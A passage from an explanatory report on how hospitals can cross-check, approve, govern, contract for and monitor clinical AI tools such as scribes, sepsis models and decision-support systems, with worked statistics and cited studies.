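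It is harder to choose which parts of AI-written text clinicians should check. The CARE software flagged 8% to 24% of summary sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the hallucinations labeled by another AI model. To find omissions in long documents, however, it flagged 62% to 72% of the source sentences for review. Hospitals could instead focus review on details where an error is especially dangerous. For example, doctors could compare every allergy, drug and dose with the source and read the rest of the note more quickly.

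Hospitals that target their review would still need to check a random sample of the material that gets less attention, because the targeting may also miss errors. NHS England requires staff to check each output before relying on it, so hospitals in England can't skip any, but they can spend more time on the notes and details that need it most.

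## Cross-checking outputs with a second reader, model or rule

When a clinician overlooks an error in an AI's output, a second check may stop it from reaching the patient. This check can be another clinician, another AI model, a fixed rule such as a dose limit, or a comparison with the source record. A hospital can also set the software to refer a case to a clinician when the evidence for its answer is weak. Each helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first check misses.

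### What two checks let through

Suppose two checks each catch 80% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second check catches 80% of the errors the first one missed, and only 4% (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 20% get past both, the same as with one check.

Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If the checks miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the errors, and φ is the correlation between their misses, then:

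share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + φ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

If two checks each catch 80% of errors, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16φ. The table shows the results for 1,000 notes containing 30 harmful errors, six of which a single check would miss.

| Correlation between misses (φ) | Errors missed by both | Errors left out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 2.4 |
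| 0.5 | 12% | 3.6 |
| 1 (identical) | 20% | 6 |

Two checks can miss the same errors even when neither influences the other, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose both checks always catch the obvious half of the errors, and each catches 60% of the other half. Each catches 80% of all errors, but 16% of the hard half, or 8% of all errors, get past both. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 1986 experiment in which researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a computer program through a million tests each. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

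A second check also raises false alarms. Suppose each check wrongly flags 10% of correct notes, the two checks are independent, and each of the 30 errors is in a different note.

| Rule | Errors caught out of 30 | False alarms in 970 correct notes |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 24 | 97 |
| Two checks, act if either flags the note | 29 | 184 |
| Two checks, act only if both flag it | 19 | 10 |

Acting on either flag catches five more errors but adds 87 false alarms, which would take more than seven hours to clear at five minutes each. Acting only when both checks flag an output removes most false alarms but catches fewer errors than a single check would.

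### Measuring the overlap

When clinicians and a model judge the same cases separately, a hospital can count the mistakes they share. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes such an audit before the hospital starts using the model, and gives a made-up example with 1,000 cases.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
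| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases. Here both are wrong in 15, about twice as many, although the correlation is only 0.10. The paper suggests that a hospital might reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected if errors were independent.

That limit looks too strict to be practical. At these error rates, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits. The model in the example is right in 80 of the 95 cases the clinician gets wrong, so it could help a great deal if staff can tell those 80 from the 60 in which only the model is wrong. Under the paper's proposal, a second clinician would review every disagreement, at least 140 of the 1,000 cases. Its authors know of no hospital that has published such an audit of its own cases.

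A model can lose independence when it answers after the clinician. In an analysis of 58 cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, cited in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, the model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first.

### When two models share a blind spot

Two AI models may make the same mistake because they were trained on similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Upgrading both models may therefore leave fewer errors but make the remaining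 ones more alike.

Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that the grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. If a hospital checks its AI scribe with another model from the same company, the measured error rate may therefore be too low.

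A majority vote among many models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option and could outvote those that were right.

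Both studies used exam-style questions. A model that checks a note against the transcript is given the facts, so its errors may overlap less with the scribe's.

A second model can improve medical advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. One model made recommendations, and one or two others revised them to reduce harm. The five best three-model teams scored 8.0 percentage points higher for safety than the five best single models (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 12.1). Teams of different models from different companies did better than teams of three copies of one model. Some of the gain may be luck, because the researchers tested far more teams than single models and compared only the best of each.

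Omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test, made up 76.6% of the severe errors in that study. A second model that looks only for dangerous recommendations would therefore miss most of the severe errors. A hospital may also gain more by pairing a model with a person than with a second model. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which the models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled physicians' errors.

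### Replacing some second readings in breast screening

The MASAI trial used AI risk scores to replace some second readings of mammograms, and the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

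| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Larger or more advanced interval cancers (T2+) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI-supported screening would raise the interval cancer rate by no more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly met its target, but it did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. The gain in sensitivity is stronger evidence of a benefit, although sensitivity did not improve for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

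Two radiologists working without AI missed about a quarter of the cancers. Some of those tumours may not have been visible on the mammogram, in which case no second reader could have found them. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* also cites evidence that cancers radiologists find difficult tend to be difficult for AI too.

MASAI is the clearest case of a cross-check that saved staff time without adding false alarms. But the trial tested the AI's risk scores and markings together, so it can't show which of them raised detection.

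### Having AI check the clinician

AI can also check a clinician's work. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the record during each visit. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, and red for a warning the clinician must acknowledge. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship.

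*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits after Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians the tool. Physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with it. The drop in treatment errors amounts to one fewer visit with such an error for every 14 visits. Together, these figures imply that roughly half of visits with the tool still had a treatment error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

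The physicians' ratings also show how well the tool's final colour matched the quality of care.

| Final colour | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors | Errors in ordering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |

A red signal was a useful warning about diagnosis and treatment, but it did not indicate whether the clinician had ordered the right tests. A third of the treatment plans that ended on green still contained an error. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether there was an error, with agreement of only 0.22 to 0.29 on a kappa-like scale, so some mismatches between the signals and the physicians' ratings may be the raters' mistakes.

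Clinicians often ignored the warnings at first. In the first month, treatment errors fell by 4.3%, which could have been due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how often they left a red warning unresolved compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians for whom the tool ran silently, without showing its warnings. Timing also mattered. In early tests, the check ran when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to change it.

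A later randomised trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether patients did better when their clinician had the tool. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Experts did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool.

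The trial may have been too small to show clearly better outcomes alongside the better ratings, since failures were rarer than its designers expected. The tool may also have improved the notes more than the care. Raters in both studies worked from the written record, which could have looked better simply because AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more. Individual patients may still have benefited. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi credited the tool with helping to find an infant's heart defect that the officer would otherwise have missed.

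Computing cost only $0.04 per patient, and the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. Experts judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. At that rate, a network with 1,000 visits a day would receive about 17 pieces of bad advice daily if 40% of visits produced one red alert. Ignored alerts were a bigger problem than bad advice, since clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases and the experts considered 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified.

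### Checking text against its source

A second model can compare AI-written text with the transcript or chart. In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) developed MedVAL, a method for training such checkers, and tested it on 840 AI-written texts that physicians had marked. The physicians marked hallucinations, omissions and statements that exaggerated or understated certainty or urgency.

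To train a checker without physicians' labels, the researchers had one model write accurate and deliberately corrupted texts. A second model estimated how badly each text departed from the source, and they kept the examples on which the two models agreed. This method is inexpensive, but it may teach the checker little about errors that neither model detects.

When ten models classified texts as safe or unsafe, training raised their average F1 score from 66% to 83%. F1 combines the share of unsafe texts that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. On texts that several physicians had marked, the best results were about as good as a single physician's.

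A checker with an F1 of 83% can produce many false alarms in a hospital, where harmful errors are rarer than in a test set. For example, a checker that flags 83% of unsafe texts and 17% of safe ones would have an F1 of 83% if half of the texts were unsafe. If 30 of 1,000 hospital notes contained harmful errors, it would catch about 25 of them but also flag about 165 safe notes. Reading the 190 flagged notes at five minutes each would take about 16 hours, compared with 83 hours for reading every note.

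Detectors designed for ordinary text may do worse on clinical notes. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025) found that they performed poorly on summaries of medical consultations, and that success on planted errors did not reliably predict success on natural ones. A hospital should therefore test a detector on errors its own doctors have found in real notes, as well as on planted ones. It should also test a vendor's built-in checker this way, such as the "adversarial AI" that Pieces credited for its low error rate.

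Checking a summary against its source cannot catch an error already in the source, because a summary that copies the error accurately would pass. Eyal Klang, a researcher at Mount Sinai in New York, warns in the institution's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that a fabricated recommendation in a discharge note can go unnoticed and that AI may repeat it as standard care.

### Fixed rules and built-in reminders

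A fixed rule is easy to test because it gives the same answer every time. Before AI Consult, Penda used decision trees in its record system to remind clinicians of national guidelines for some common conditions. According to Korom and colleagues, adherence rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, though Penda was also making other improvements. The rules covered too few situations to fix wider problems with diagnosis and treatment.

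Those figures do not show how many AI errors a dose or allergy rule would catch, but errors that Fox and colleagues found in AI scribes' notes suggest where such rules would fail. One scribe halved a paracetamol dose, which a maximum-dose rule would have passed because it only flags doses that are too high. Another invented an aspirin allergy, and an allergy rule would have compounded the error by warning doctors against a drug the patient might need. Rules work best when someone has already checked the drug and allergy lists they rely on.

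A hospital or vendor can also add a safety reminder to the model's instructions. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Mount Sinai-led experiment published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. Researchers gave 20 models unsafe instructions in 601 prepared cases, with and without brief reminders to verify the request or refer it to someone else. With the reminders, harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

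The reminder is easy to add, but about six in ten of the harmful choices remained. The model is also still checking its own answer, so the reminder can't supply knowledge the model lacks. When researchers repeated a case ten times, the model gave the same type of answer every time in 80.4% of the groups, and some of the other groups included both safe and harmful choices. A hospital should therefore run each test case several times, and include safe requests to find out whether the reminder makes the model refer too many of them.

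### Referring cases with thin evidence

Software can sort cases so that clinicians review only those it is less likely to get right. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small model that can run on a hospital's own computers. The model gathers a patient's history and test results and reaches a diagnosis. The system then hides the diagnosis and reasoning and has the same model rate whether the evidence is enough to support any diagnosis.

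The model was wrong in 88 of 551 stored cases covering seven common acute conditions. The researchers accepted the half of the cases with the highest evidence scores and sent the rest to review.

| | Cases | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without review | About 275 | 3 (1%) |
| Sent to a clinician | About 276 | 85 (31%) |

Under the rule, 37 wrong diagnoses would remain if clinicians caught 60% of the errors they reviewed. Reviewing all 551 cases at the same catch rate would leave 35, so the rule would halve the review work but leave about two more errors. Rating the evidence added less than 0.3% to the computing time of a consultation.

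The rule worked less well in patients with acute abdominal pain, where accuracy in the accepted half was 96.7%, too close to the researchers' 95% minimum to rely on. They instead ran each consultation five times and accepted diagnoses on which the runs agreed. This raised accuracy to 99.0% but took five times the computing. In a test across many specialties, the model was right in only 48% of cases, and the protocol sent every case to a clinician.

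Repetition did not help when key scans were missing or tumours were unusual, because the model could give the same wrong diagnosis each time. One of the two lead researchers works for Mindray, a medical electronics company, and the tests used stored cases rather than live patients. Before accepting any diagnosis without review, a hospital would need to repeat the test on its own patients and decide whether even a 1% error rate is acceptable for the conditions involved.

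### Matching the check to the error

| Likely error | Check to try first | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose, or a drug the patient is allergic to | Fixed rule | Doses that are too low, and allergies missing from the record |
| Invented symptom, finding or drug | Comparison with the recording or chart | Errors already in the source |
| Omission from a note | A second reader or model that lists the important facts before seeing the note | Facts that both consider unimportant |
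| Wrong diagnosis | A clinician who answers before seeing the AI's diagnosis | Cases that are hard for both |
| Diagnosis based on incomplete tests | Referral to a clinician | Wrong diagnoses for which the evidence looks sufficient |

A hospital can decide whether to keep a second check by counting the harmful errors that only this check catches and the hours staff spend on its flags. If the check finds two extra errors in 1,000 notes and takes 16 hours, staff spend eight hours for each error found. That may be worthwhile for a wrong chemotherapy dose, but probably not for a headache recorded with the wrong date.

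## Deciding to go live and settling who answers for errors

After a hospital tests a tool, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough to let it affect patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?* describes how several US health systems do this. At UC Irvine Health in California, a team of informatics, IT and clinical leaders monitors how tools perform. Valley Health System in New Jersey has vendors fill in a questionnaire about the model's design, bias, retraining and hallucinations. Its AI task force then assesses the risk and makes recommendations, but clinicians decide which products suit their patients.

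The leaders Becker's interviewed wanted tools to be accurate, transparent and under clinicians' control, but none gave a numerical threshold. A committee could approve almost any tool by that standard. The committee should set its own limits in writing before anyone sees the results.

The committee needs a clinician who will use the tool, an analyst who can explain the test results, and a manager who can find staff time for alerts or checking. If the hospital has invested in the vendor, as two health systems did in Pieces, the people responsible for that investment should not vote. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, advises organisations to decide who is accountable before they introduce AI, and to check whether an existing committee could do the work.

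### The results a committee needs

A committee should ask for these results before it approves a tool:

- accuracy on the hospital's own patients or notes, using a definition of a case or an error that clinicians agreed on in advance
- the same figures for groups of patients in whom the tool might do worse
- the number of alerts per shift, or minutes of checking per note, and who will do that work
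- the share of planted errors that reviewers caught, if the hospital is relying on human review
- the same measurements for the care patients get now

A committee can't tell whether a tool's error rate is acceptable without knowing the error rate of present care. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, two radiologists working without AI missed about a quarter of the cancers. A committee that insisted on near-perfect sensitivity would have rejected a system that did better than those radiologists. The fair comparison is between clinicians with the tool and clinicians without it. A committee should also ask whether a simpler tool would be enough, such as the built-in guideline reminders that Penda Health used before it had AI Consult.

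### A scribe that passes on average

Suppose a group of clinics is considering an AI scribe. The group decides in advance that doctors using the scribe must not sign notes with harmful errors more often than doctors who write their own, either overall or in visits that need an interpreter. Reviewers compare 1,000 signed notes drafted by the scribe and 1,000 written by doctors with recordings of the visits, without knowing which notes are which. The invented results below show how a tool can pass one condition and fail the other.

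| Visits | Notes of each kind | Harmful error without the scribe | Harmful error with the scribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interpreter | 900 | 45 (5%) | 27 (3%) |
| Interpreter | 100 | 6 (6%) | 15 (15%) |
| All visits | 1,000 | 51 (5.1%) | 42 (4.2%) |

The scribe passes overall but fails badly in visits with an interpreter. With only 100 notes of each kind, the true gap could be from about 1 to 17 percentage points, but even the low end would be worse than present care.

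The average also depends on the clinics' mix of patients. If half of the visits needed an interpreter, the same error rates would produce harmful errors in 9% of notes with the scribe and 5.5% without it, so the scribe would also fail overall. Another clinic group with more of these visits could make its notes worse by copying the first group's decision.

The committee can approve the scribe only for visits without an interpreter, have doctors write their own notes for the rest, and ask the vendor to fix the problem before a new test. This works only if doctors can easily tell which visits are excluded and have time to write those notes.

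A tool can also be accurate enough but need more staff time than a hospital has. At Tufts, ten-minute checks on every patient the sepsis model flagged would have taken nurses nearly ten hours a day across three hospitals. If those hospitals could spare only six hours a day, they would have to find more nurses, leave the alerts off, or raise the cut-off for flagging patients and miss more cases.

### A staged start with stop conditions

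A staged start limits how many patients are affected if the tests missed something. WakeMed, a health system in North Carolina, begins with small pilots among "engaged clinicians" before expanding, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Such clinicians are easier to recruit, but they may check the output more carefully than their colleagues will. The next stage should include some doctors who did not volunteer, and the hospital should measure errors again before it expands the rollout further.

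Each stage needs written stop conditions that specify the measure, its limit, who checks it and who can switch the tool off. The clinics in the example might pause the scribe the same day if an error in a signed note seriously harms a patient or the vendor changes the model without warning. They also need a limit for ordinary errors, which they can measure by comparing a random sample of signed notes with the recordings.

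That limit has to allow for chance. The clinics expect harmful errors in 3% of notes and would certainly want to stop at 10%, which is twice the rate in notes that doctors write alone.

| Notes checked | Pause if this many have a harmful error | Chance of pausing if the true rate is 3% | Chance of pausing if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 2% | 57% |
| 200 | 12 | 2% | 98% |

Both rules rarely stop a scribe that is working as expected. But a check of 50 notes would miss the higher error rate more than four times in ten. If the clinics can review only 50 notes a week, they should combine four weeks of results before expanding the pilot.

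A stop condition is useful only if the hospital can do without the tool. The four health systems in the largest study of Epic's second sepsis model could not switch off their alerts for research because patient care relied on them. During a pilot, staff should keep practising the methods they used before, so that pausing the tool does not create a new danger.

### Guidance and binding rules

The main US guidance for these decisions is *Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, technology companies and patient advocates. According to *AI Governance in Health Care*, an overview by the law firm Baker Donelson, the guidance adapts a general framework for managing AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In May 2026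 CHAI added playbooks that turn the principles into steps, with a minimum set of controls for organisations of different sizes.

The Joint Commission also offers a certification based on the guidance. The certification assesses how an organisation governs AI, not individual products. A certified hospital should have a committee, written procedures and records of its decisions, but it could still start using an inaccurate AI scribe.

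AHRQ's brief is more useful for comparing products. It suggests that hospitals judge every tool by the same criteria, including accuracy in the relevant patients, openness about data and updates, fit with existing work, and effects on equity and safety. It also recommends that hospitals define who selects, reviews and monitors each tool, and consider how to tell patients about it. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems* describes an AMA toolkit with worksheets, sample forms and example policies.

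All of this guidance is voluntary. Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations 2026* (2026) points out that no national policy governs how hospitals adopt AI that is not a medical device. Some more general laws do bind them:

- A federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. The AMA opposed this part of the rule when the government proposed it.
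- Federal privacy law applies to the patient data that a tool uses.
- Texas requires practitioners to disclose when they use AI for diagnosis, and to review all records that AI creates.
- Arizona will require documented consent before services involving AI from January 2027.

The Section 1557 rule could matter to the clinics in the example. They found that the scribe did worse in visits with interpreters, so they would struggle to show reasonable efforts if they used it in those visits anyway.

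Voluntary guidance can also matter in court. Baker Donelson, a law firm that sells advice on the subject, expects certification to help a hospital show that it took reasonable care, and thinks organisations without a comparable framework may face closer scrutiny. This is only a prediction, but the underlying suggestion to keep the test results, the committee's reasons and a record of each change is sensible and easy to follow.

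### Who is liable when a tool is wrong

Courts have had few chances to decide who pays when clinical AI harms someone. Brady reports no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes as of September 2026, though Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, warned that this "doesn't mean there are zero". Most injuries caused by negligence never lead to a claim, according to NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides from a malpractice insurance programme for nurses. The absence of public cases is therefore weak evidence that scribes are safe.

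A patient who sues has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and that a breach of that duty injured them. According to NSO, an AI developer may not owe the patient a duty if a clinician reviews the output. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

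If other courts followed that reasoning, vendors could protect themselves with a sentence in the contract, no matter how little the doctor knew about the software. But other courts may reject it. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

In late October 2026 the AMA published a brief that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the brief's argument that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of a tool's development and deployment is outside their control. In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians who use a tool as intended. It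 also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose performance data, and hospitals and insurers that require physicians to use a particular product to answer for harmful errors that result.

The scribe example shows how responsibility might fall on each party.

| What happened | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The note halves a dose that the doctor had just told the patient, and the doctor signs it | The physician, by checking doses before signing |
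| The vendor knew that the scribe did badly with interpreters and did not disclose it | The developer |
| The clinics found the problem in their own test, but managers required doctors to use the scribe for every visit | The organisation |

These judgments are about prevention, and a court might decide differently. In the second and third cases, the physician still signed a faulty note and is responsible for it under current practice.

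### Tools the physician could not test

A physician can check an AI scribe's note against a conversation they took part in. Most other tools are harder for physicians to judge from their own cases. A physician who sees two sepsis cases a month will see 24 in a year. If a sepsis model flags 60% of them, its true sensitivity could still be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. So one physician's experience cannot show whether the vendor's figure is right, and physicians usually lack access to the data that could.

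Sometimes the physician can't even check the individual case. The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the physician may be unable to verify. Legal and medical experts also worry that triage software could underestimate how ill a patient is without the attending doctor knowing. Christopher Myers of the Carey Business School, quoted by Medical Economics, compared expecting physicians to understand and apply AI perfectly on their own to expecting pilots to design their planes while flying them.

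However, protecting physicians from lawsuits, as the AMA proposes, would give them one less reason to check the output, and review already misses many errors. If a state protected physicians while vendors kept using licence terms to avoid liability, an injured patient might have nobody to claim against. A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems by keeping physicians liable for errors they had the information and time to catch, and making the organisation or developer liable for flaws that only a test on many patients could reveal.

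Each group has an interest in where the burden falls. The AMA wants more of it on developers and on organisations that require a tool. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because many systems are hard to inspect from outside. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, is urging the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add work regardless of a product's risk. Until lawmakers or courts settle who is responsible, the answer will depend largely on a hospital's contract.

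### Contract terms

| Term | What the hospital should secure | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to test data | The vendor's methods, definitions and results, including results for different groups of patients | The hospital cannot tell whether the vendor's figure applies to its patients |
| Notice of changes | A warning before each update, with time to repeat key tests | The hospital goes on relying on results for an older version |
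| Right to audit and publish | Permission to measure errors on its own records and share the results | Other hospitals have to discover the same fault themselves |
| Indemnity | The vendor pays for claims caused by faults in its product | The hospital or physician pays for an error neither could have found |
| Power to switch off | The right to pause the tool or return to an earlier version at any time, without a penalty | The tool keeps running while the parties argue |

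Baker Donelson recommends many of these terms. But the indemnities it lists cover privacy, security, intellectual property and regulatory violations, and a patient's injury from a wrong output may not fall under any of these. A hospital should ask for an indemnity that explicitly covers such injuries. It should also check who must compensate whom under each indemnity, since a clause can require the hospital to compensate the vendor. The AMA's framework targets vendor indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). Even a good indemnity is worth little if a small vendor cannot pay, so the hospital should ask for proof of insurance.

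Baker Donelson reports that most vendor agreements also make the healthcare organisation responsible for notifying patients and getting their consent. Patients have brought proposed class actions against Sharp HealthCare in California and the dental company Heartland Dental, alleging that AI tools recorded them without proper consent. Some of the laws behind such claims set damages for each visit or violation, so failing to get consent could cost far more than an AI scribe saves.

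Hospitals that adapt a tool may take on more legal risk. A discussion draft of a federal AI bill from March 2026 would let courts treat an organisation as a developer if it "substantially modif[ies]" a system. The draft is not law, and it is unclear whether refitting a sepsis model to local patients would count. A hospital should still agree with the vendor on who is responsible for errors in the refitted version, because the model may need refitting to be safe.

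### The small-hospital objection

Many hospitals lack the staff to do all this. In 2024 Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said he knew of no US health system that could do the validation AI needs, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*. Sanford Health, which has 48 medical centres in the Midwest, sends new AI products through a governance committee and then has its data analysts validate them. David Newman, its chief medical officer for virtual care, said this took enormous resources, still relied partly on outside studies, and was hardly sustainable for smaller systems.

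Waiting can also harm patients. According to a *New England Journal of Medicine* article excerpted by Ethical Psychology, fear of liability can make organisations too cautious, and failing to adopt new tools may at some point become malpractice. In the scribe example, a clinic that sees 1,000 patients a month without interpreters would have about 20 more notes with harmful errors for every month it delayed. The case against waiting is much weaker for tools with no good evidence of benefit, because nobody knows whether a delay harms patients.

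One proposed answer was CHAI's 2024 plan for a network of shared "assurance labs" to test models for hospitals. The labs would have no commercial ties to the vendors, use data representing the patients of each region, and report results on a standard label. CHAI's later certification programme with the Joint Commission assesses organisations and does not test products. Baker Donelson's 2026 overview of that programme does not mention the labs and tells hospitals to keep validating tools locally, so a small hospital should not plan on finding a lab report for the product it wants.

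Labs would also have solved only part of the problem. Califf argued that a hospital has to validate AI in the situation where staff will use it. A laboratory can test how well a sepsis model ranks patients in stored records, but not whether a night nurse in a particular hospital has time to respond.

Regional testing, in which hospitals pool their results, would help most when each hospital has few cases. A hospital with 40 sepsis cases a year could measure a sensitivity of 60% only to within about 15 percentage points. Ten such hospitals together could measure it to within five. But each hospital would still need to set its own cut-off, since the right one varied widely even among the four health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model.

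The hospitals could measure the model's accuracy together, since this requires experts to identify the true cases. Each hospital could then run the model for a few weeks without showing staff its alerts, and count them. This takes no expert review and shows whether staff could handle that many. The hospitals would need contracts that let them share results.

Vendors could also pay for independent trials. A 250-hour review of 3,000 summaries is a lot for one small hospital, but it comes to only five hours per buyer if 50 hospitals rely on the result. Vendors have the most to gain from the sale, so it is reasonable for them to pay, but paying must not give them control over the result. OpenAI funded the first large study of Penda's tool and also took part in the analysis, so the study was less independent than a buyer should want. It would be better for outside researchers to choose the hospitals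 and cases, publish their plan in advance, and report the results whatever they show. The AMA has called for third parties to judge whether clinical AI tools explain their outputs well enough, according to The Hearing Review, but an output can be wrong even when its explanation is clear.

The quickest way to save effort is to check low-risk tools less. The AMA supports governance in proportion to a tool's intended use and potential harm. Parkview Health in Indiana sorts tools into high, medium and low risk. It rigorously validates those that influence diagnosis or treatment and gives tools such as scheduling assistants a lighter review. Baker Donelson puts AI scribes in the middle risk tier and software that drafts claims and appeals in the lowest.

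A hospital should not treat every administrative tool as low-risk, because some can harm patients. A scheduling tool double-booked patients at the University of California, San Francisco, and an error in an appeal can deprive a patient of the treatment the appeal was meant to secure. A committee should ask what happens to the patient if the output is wrong and whether anyone would notice in time. A tool that decides who gets a full appointment would therefore need more testing than one that suggests wording for a staff newsletter, which would need almost none.

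For a small hospital, the practical course is to prefer tools that outside researchers have tested in similar hospitals, run a short silent test for workload and obvious faults, and start with a few users. If a tool could delay or change treatment, nobody independent has tested it, and the hospital can't test it alone or with partners, the hospital should wait.

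## Monitoring the tool and reporting its failures

A tool that passed every test can still get worse after a hospital starts using it, even if the software doesn't change. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, attributes this drift to changes in patients, clinical practice, equipment, coding systems, how common a disease is, and the data that other systems send to the tool. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, models built on data from earlier patients performed unpredictably, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, which also reports that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the clinical AI tools they use.

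Some failures are sudden. For example, if a laboratory switches from reporting lactate in millimoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre, a normal result of 1 becomes 9, and a sepsis model built for the old unit will classify a healthy patient as dangerously ill. A hospital can catch this kind of fault within a day by automatically counting missing and implausible values.

A vendor can also change the software without telling anyone, for example by replacing the language model behind an AI scribe. The hospital's test results then apply to a version it no longer uses.

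Staff may also use a tool for work nobody tested. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, which lets clinicians write their own instructions for searching and summarising charts. Staff ran 752 different tasks a total of 15,322 times, but only two had completed central review for use across the organisation. Reviewing all 752 would be wasteful, since the average task ran about 20 times. The paper recommends logging every use, letting staff report errors where they see them, and reviewing a task more closely as more people rely on it.

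### When a model's success looks like error

A prediction model's performance is harder to measure after launch because staff act on its alerts. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without extra treatment, 40 of those 100 would deteriorate, along with 10 of the other 900. Staff treat the flagged patients and prevent 20 of the 40 cases.

| | If staff never saw the alerts | When staff act on the alerts |
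|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The model is as good as it was before, and 20 patients are better off. But a hospital that mistook the lower figures for drift might switch the model off.

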